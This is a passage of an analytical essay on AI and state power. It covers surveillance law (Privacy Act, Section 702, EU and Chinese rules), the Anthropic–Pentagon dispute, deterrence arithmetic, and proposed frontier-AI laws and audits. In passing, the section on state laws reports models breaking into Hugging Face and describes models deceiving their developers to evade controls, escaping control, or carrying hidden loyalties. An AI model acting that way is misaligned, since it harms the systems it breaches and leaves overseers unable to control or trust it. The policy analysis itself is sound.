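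The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the merging of data by forbidding a federal agency to give a person's record to another agency without her consent, unless an exception applies. The widest exception is for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. This is an American version of purpose limitation, but each agency writes its own list of routine uses. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not protect the woman with the app. It also doesn't cover a data broker's database that officers only search online.

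In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share records more freely to find waste and fraud. Federal auditors estimated that the government made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year, and comparing databases is a good way to find some of them, such as pensions still paid to people who have died. But agencies can also use shared records for other purposes. In April 2025 the tax authority agreed to help immigration officers find people under criminal investigation for ignoring orders to leave the country. The officers asked about some 1.28 million people and got addresses for about 47,000. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked further sharing because officials had not met the conditions in tax law, which is stricter than the Privacy Act. Immigrants had given their addresses after years of assurances that paying tax would not expose them, and if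 they stop filing tax returns, the government loses revenue as well as trust.

### Searching Americans' messages under Section 702

The largest American programme that compels platforms to hand over data is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a warrant for each target. A special court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules once a year. The resulting database also includes messages Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it for an American by name without a judge's approval.

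Officials consider the programme indispensable. According to members of the congressional intelligence committees, about 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*). A former National Security Agency lawyer told Congress in January that it had helped to disrupt terrorist attacks, respond to ransomware and find Chinese hackers in a transport network (NEPM, *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance*, 2026). The public can't check most of these claims, but few critics deny that the intelligence is valuable. They object mainly to searching it for information about Americans without a warrant.

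The FBI has improperly searched data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) for information on peaceful protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a political campaign. *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*, a civil liberties group's article on EIN Presswire, puts the number of improper searches at about 4,000 even after the FBI tightened its rules. FBI director Kash Patel says that more than 99% of searches now comply. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the FISA court, in an unpublished ruling, criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as a search. If so, Patel's figure leaves out the searches that most need checking. Tuccille (2026), in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew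 FISA's Section 702*, also reports a sharp rise during 2025 in searches for the messages of journalists and of political and religious groups. Some of those searches may have been proper, but the status of the independent board that would normally examine them is uncertain after Trump dismissed its Democratic members.

In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a tie of 212 to 212. Congress then renewed the programme for two years without that requirement. After a short extension, the law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Democrats had refused to renew it because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily.

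The lapse of Section 702 has changed little so far, because the court's last approval lets collection continue until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the agencies had not seen a substantial fall in what they collect, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He wants a renewal soon in case companies stop cooperating. Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want Congress to act before control of it changes in January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). More than two dozen groups have asked leaders not to slip a renewal into the defence budget. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argue that warrants for searches and a ban on buying data have become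 more urgent because AI makes it cheap to analyse Americans' records in bulk.

### European limits and their exceptions

Under EU law, unlike under the third-party doctrine, people keep their rights over data they have given to a company. A public body needs a legal basis to collect or reuse the data, and the use must be necessary and proportionate. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which devised the test for reusing data, applied similar reasoning in 2023 when it ruled against laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg run automated analysis across their databases. It accepted that police may link records, but only when a sufficiently serious threat justifies it.

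The AI Act adds bans that have applied since February 2025. One covers social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people over time by their behaviour or personality and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. A city that denied someone housing because of a low score for political posts would break this ban. Another forbids building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, as the American company Clearview AI has done, or from security cameras. This second ban covers only faces, so data protection law sets the limits on an agency that scrapes people's written opinions. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, where governments are most secretive.

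The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, shows how a state can get company data without an open-ended power. A public body may require a company to hand over data needed to respond to an emergency, such as a flood, if it can't get the data in time by other means. It must state its purpose, use the data only for that purpose, and delete the data when it no longer needs it. It may not use this power to investigate crimes or collect taxes. A flood agency could use it to ask a phone company where crowds were stranded, but the police could not use it to find out who had been looting. They would need a separate order under criminal law. That will sometimes delay an arrest, but people are more likely to keep their phones on in a disaster if rescuers can't pass their location to the police.

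### Articles 33 to 37 of China's privacy law

China's Personal Information Protection Law binds state organs as well as companies (Article 33). State organs may handle personal information only within their legal powers and procedures, and only as far as their duties require (Article 34). They must notify people unless another law requires secrecy or notice would obstruct their work (Article 35). They must store the data in mainland China and assess the security risk before sending any abroad (Article 36). These rules also apply to other bodies that perform public functions under a law or regulation (Article 37).

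Article 34 of China's Personal Information Protection Law reads much like a purpose limitation rule, but its effect depends largely on how broadly other laws define the state's duties, and the police and security agencies have wide ones. The National Intelligence Law tells organisations to support intelligence work, and the Data Security Law obliges them to cooperate when the police or security agencies need data. The exception to the notice requirement in Article 35 fits most investigations, so the people affected will seldom know. If a state organ breaks the rules, Article 68 leaves it to a superior body to order a correction and discipline the officials, while companies face heavy fines. The Communist Party oversees the agencies, their superiors and the courts.

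In June 2022, people tried to travel to Zhengzhou to recover savings that several rural banks had frozen. City officials turned the health codes on 1,317 depositors' phones red, which under the pandemic rules stopped them from moving about. The state had collected health data to control a disease and used them to prevent a protest. After public outrage, the city's disciplinary body punished five officials. The case shows that officials in China can be punished for such misuse, but here the punishment came because of publicity. The depositors could also easily see that their codes had changed, whereas few people could tell that an algorithm had marked them for closer surveillance.

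Since July 2025 China has also offered a national digital identity, which people can use to sign in to platforms without giving them their real names. The government says this protects users because fewer companies will hold their identity numbers. That is true, and the protection matters because Chinese platforms have leaked a lot of personal data. But the scheme also lets a service that the police help to run record who signs in where, so it is a poor choice for anyone whose main worry is the state. It is voluntary for now.

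### Anthropic and the Department of War

In most of these cases the state already had the data and wanted to use it more. The company whose AI analyzes the data may object to that use, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) is still in the courts.

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September the department began to insist that Claude be available for all lawful uses. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the military could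 still use Claude to develop weapons, analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the department's wording. Anthropic refused two days later.

The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was already illegal. Amodei pointed out that agencies may lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore have allowed the kind of surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent. If the department had no such plans, the clause prohibiting mass surveillance would have restricted it little in practice. But the department objected to giving any supplier a say over lawful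 operations, and it could reasonably fear disputes about where surveillance of foreigners ends and surveillance of Americans begins.

The government did far more than end the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside their military work. The government used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

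In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again on 27 August. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that it had violated the company's freedom of speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute, 2–1. That statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to disrupt its function. The majority held that Anthropic does this openly by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its good intentions don't matter. It found the two rulings consistent because the statute in the California case refers to an "adversary", while the one in the D.C. case refers to "any person".

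The majority had evidence that Claude's built-in limits had already stopped it from doing tasks government users asked for, and that a dispute over an operation abroad had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote the law against saboteurs, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor must accept the secretary's terms or risk being labeled a national security threat.

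Her point applies more strongly to the label than to the refusal to buy. An army shouldn't have to depend on software that may refuse an order, and it can choose another supplier for that reason alone. The label also stops the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it, which gives the government much more leverage than cancelling a contract would. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by the end of November, so the Pentagon's exclusion still stands,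 while Lin's ruling keeps the wider measures on hold.

### Whether a supplier should set the limits

A company has the same right as anyone else to refuse work it thinks is wrong. Its refusal can take effect immediately, whereas Congress has debated government purchases of data for years. A supplier also understands what its model can do better than most legislators do. Replacing officials with software removes people who might have refused an improper order, which could help a would-be dictator. Building limits into the software restores a little of that resistance.

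However, nobody elected Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company selling a critical system while keeping control over its lawful use. Many of Anthropic's supporters would find this objection stronger if the company had refused to let Claude investigate tax evasion by the rich, or had insisted on more surveillance. How well a company's restrictions work as a check depends on whether its owner has good opinions. A supplier also sees little of what happens on classified networks, and it has a great deal of money at stake when it decides whether to complain.

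The limit also lasts only as long as every capable supplier keeps to it. OpenAI agreed terms with the department in the same week that Anthropic refused. After criticism, it announced in March that it had amended the contract to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including through bought data. That is close to what Anthropic had wanted, so the department evidently accepts such wording from some suppliers. But the department could replace any supplier at the next renewal, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. A model a few months behind the most advanced ones is good enough to sort location records, and its developer can't set conditions on how the department uses it.

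Contract terms are therefore defensible as a stopgap while the law lets agencies buy data they may not seize, but they are a poor substitute for changing that law. If Congress banned these purchases, the limit would bind every agency and every supplier, the public could read it, and voters could remove the people who wrote it. Agencies could still argue for exceptions, as they do for Section 702. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and they and outside groups plan to examine federal agencies' AI surveillance tools, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the current Congress doesn't renew Section 702 first, the new one will have until 17 March to decide whether to add a warrant rule and a ban on purchases to it.

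## Whether the law can be enforced against those who are ahead

A ban on buying personal data would restrain an agency only if breaking it cost more than it gained. The same goes for every other limit on the holder of an edge in AI. The economist Gary Becker put the idea into a formula in 1968. If breaking a rule brings a gain of G, and the violator has a probability p of paying a penalty F, the rule deters when

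pF > G.

### What real fines would deter

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing its model a month early. On a turnover of $70 billion, about what OpenAI now takes in a year, the largest possible fine is $2.1 billion, which would deter the developer if it thought the chance of paying was more than one in seven. But the limit depends on the previous year's turnover, so the faster a company is growing, the less the fine deters it. OpenAI's turnover in 2025 was only about $13 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not go much above $390 million, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed 77%.

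Many violations may also never lead to a fine. If half of all violations come to light, and the authority pursues half of those and wins half of its cases, one violation in eight leads to a fine. At that rate, even a $2.1 billion fine would not deter the developer, because the expected fine would be about $260 million. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. The Commission's two fines on Google in July 2026 came to €890 million, roughly a day's revenue for its parent company, under a law that allows up to 10% of a year's turnover.

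New York City's law on personalized prices sets a maximum fine of $1,000 per violation, which is large compared with what a shop gains from one customer. A shop that charges someone $20 more because of her data loses money if it pays the full fine in more than one in fifty cases. If every overcharged customer counts as a violation, a shop that does this to 100,000 people gains $2 million and risks $100 million in fines. A small penalty per victim can therefore deter more than a huge one per company, provided the city finds out.

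### Violations nobody sees and enforcers who won't act

The city may well not find out about a violation, because a shopper can't compare her price with the one she would have paid if the shop had known nothing about her. If only one such violation in a thousand leads to a fine, a $1,000 fine deters only overcharges of less than a dollar. Legislators could raise the fine to make up for this, but courts resist penalties far out of proportion to the offence, and no company can pay more than it has. It is usually better to raise the chance that a violation leads to a fine, for example by making shops keep records of the prices they quoted and why.

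A regulator may also be unwilling to act against a company that the government depends on. The government may use the company's models, need its engineers to explain them, or count on its investment for economic growth. Nvidia shows the problem. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling, and that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the story had become public. In the same week, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, which it had previously ruled out, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. This doesn't prove that Nvidia got special treatment,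 but an official deciding whether to pursue the company would know that the president had backed its chief executive.

The formula fails completely when the violator would control the enforcer. Suppose a group tries to seize a state and succeeds with probability w, after which it runs the courts. It faces punishment only if it fails, so the law deters it when

(1 − w)pF > wG.

If plotters have a 90% chance of success, the penalty for failure must be more than nine times as large as what they hope to win to deter them, even if failure means certain punishment. No prison sentence is that heavy for someone who wants to rule a country. Laws that divide control of military AI among several officers would still help by lowering the plotters' chance of success.

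An elected leader may be able to escape punishment without a coup. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a former president can't be prosecuted for using his core constitutional powers and is presumed immune for his other official acts. A president who misuses AI in office may therefore face little or no criminal penalty. The remaining checks are elections, impeachment and judges' power to block the act itself.

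### The state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. They must also tell a state office about serious incidents within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about seven and a half minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

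New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill on the largest models, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

These laws mostly address accidents and misuse by outsiders. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A developer that cut off a rival or helped a president watch his opponents could comply with all of these duties. The summaries of in-house models are the most useful part for preventing abuse, because they give someone outside the company information about systems the public doesn't know exist.

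The definitions of a reportable incident leave gaps even for accidents. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under a separate heading, for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls.

### Auditors and the White House accord

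An outside audit needs auditors who understand frontier models, have access to the company's unreleased ones, and are independent of the company even though it pays them. Independence is the hardest of these to secure. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books while earning about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it. California's law does not require an outside audit.

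The main American promise of audits so far is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor to check both, and let independent board members review the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire the auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards in place by the end of January, and that they "will aim" to hold the board review by then too.

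The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump calls it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Its controls concern what models do on their own. A chief executive who ordered a model to help him against a rival or a government would not obviously break the accord. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board. The accord may have some indirect force, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, and the agency is already investigating several AI companies over possible deceptive practices. But the FTC's chairman also serves on the president's AI task force, so he is unlikely to enforce the accord more strictly than the president wants.

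### Employees who report wrongdoing

Much of what outsiders learn about a company's secrets comes from its staff. If n people know about a violation and each reports it with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, it comes out 87% of the time. If AI did most of the work and only ten people knew, the figure would fall to about 10%. Legal protection that raised each person's chance of reporting to 3% would increase the figure to 26%. Whistleblower laws therefore matter more as companies automate their research, though they can't fully make up for the loss of witnesses.

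California bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the gravest risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Utah's HB 286 would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in February and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

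### Models that refuse

AI models could do some of the work of protecting the public from abuse by refusing to take part in it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help any group seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic itself asks. A refusal takes effect before the harm and needs no regulator, so it could work where punishment afterwards can't.

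A built-in rule that makes a model refuse some requests depends entirely on the developer, which could train a copy without the rule and keep it in-house. An auditor would have to test the models executives actually use, and might still miss a well-hidden loyalty. American law does little to encourage such refusals. The D.C. Circuit treated Claude's built-in limits as grounds for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, so a developer that sells to the military may be penalized for including them.

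### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills would do more, but none has become law. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill sets out three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
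|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

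Each violation of most of these duties could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill forbids a developer to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and gives auditors and verifiers access to unredacted records. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and victims could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. The verifier would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases can easily claim to meet it.

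The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one a company uses only in-house. A company that ignored the order could face a fine of $10 million a day. If the model brought in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, the company would take in about $19 million a day by keeping it running. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations would probably deter companies more than the fine.

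Such a power could be abused, as the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June suggests. Under the bill, orders would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding to renew them, and a court could review them. Federal officials could not restrict a model for this kind of risk in any other way, though they might cite a different reason. The bill also relies on the department that drew criticism for its handling of Megaspeed. A post on LessWrong objects in its title that the FRONTIER Act "barely creates its implementing office."

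State attorneys general could sue as well, which would help if the federal government were reluctant to. But under the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal lawsuit over the same violations would freeze the state's case, and the freeze would lift only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could sue first and settle cheaply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill as introduced also has no channel for whistleblowers. The sponsors' June draft had protected them.

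### What would happen to the state laws

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

Companies want a single set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state requirements burden small firms most and may drive some services out of a state. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this figure depends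 on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The burden on small firms is a weak argument against the frontier laws, which apply to a handful of developers.

Opponents fear losing stronger state protections. The lawyer Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its three-year ban on state rules made it harmful overall. The July version is narrower, and in November Trahan released an outline that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

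If federal law set only a minimum, courts would have to decide whether to compare federal and state law as a whole or one duty at a time. The July bill is stricter than California's law on reporting, since it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but unlike California's law it does not protect whistleblowers. Comparing the duties separately would keep the strongest protection for each one, though companies would still face differences between states. For enforcement, a federal minimum looks better than a federal maximum, because state officials do not answer to the president and can act when he won't.

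### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. Development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. For violations, companies would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

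These penalties avoid one weakness of fines, since an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. But the definition is vague enough that developers and prosecutors could argue over whether existing models already meet it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the new department would also decide which advanced models companies may build and release. Its head would presumably answer to the president, so the bill would reduce the danger from companies more than the danger from a government that misused its control over them.

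These bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they usually need to end debate and far fewer than they would need to override a veto. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still had not agreed in December on whether federal rules should override state ones. A bill on audits and incident reports has a better chance of passing than a ban.

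### Whether heavy rules protect the leaders

Critics object that strict rules help the companies they are meant to restrain. *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, an opinion piece by Bolt (2026), warns that regulation could cement the largest companies' dominance. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has likewise warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. Trump argued nearly the opposite, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it.

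The arithmetic supports the critics if every company has the same duties. Suppose audits and reports cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.01% of OpenAI's revenue, but 10% for a company with revenue of $100 million. A requirement to get permission before training a model would be worse for newcomers, which would have to pay for staff and chips while they waited for an answer.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends it as aimed only at a handful of developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill counts affiliates together, so a large company can't avoid the rules by splitting itself up. Exempting smaller companies answers most of the objection, though a licensed verifier's approval might still give customers more confidence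 in large developers than in their small rivals.

Thresholds based on computing power have a different flaw. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A company that is behind could then build it without coming under the law. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. This matters more for models that criminals could misuse than for abuse of a lead, because the company that is ahead will usually be training with far more computation than anyone else. Duties that depend on power over others, such as giving a customer notice before cutting off its access, would burden newcomers even less, since few customers depend on them.

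### The record so far

The frontier laws have hardly any enforcement record. California's attorney general does not seem to have announced a case in the first eleven months of the state's law. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's published plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and outsiders could not inspect its records to check. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 and does not appear to have used it. The absence of known cases and fines does not show that the companies comply.

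The federal government has opposed the states' AI laws more visibly. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its first AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The FTC has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's, though the privacy group EPIC disputes that the FTC has this power. If the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make a state rewrite its law, the law may be replaced before anyone can enforce it against a developer.

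Regulators have used older laws to penalize leading companies, including Google and X in Europe and Alibaba in China. Most of these cases concerned conduct that outsiders could see, such as a page of search results, a contract that merchants had to sign or a misleading blue check mark. The cases were also slow. The Google Shopping case took nearly fourteen years from the start of the investigation to the final judgment.

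Courts have had more success in stopping government programmes than in punishing anyone for them. Even a successful court challenge can come late. When a judge stopped the tax authority from sharing more taxpayers' addresses with immigration officers, the officers already had thousands of them.
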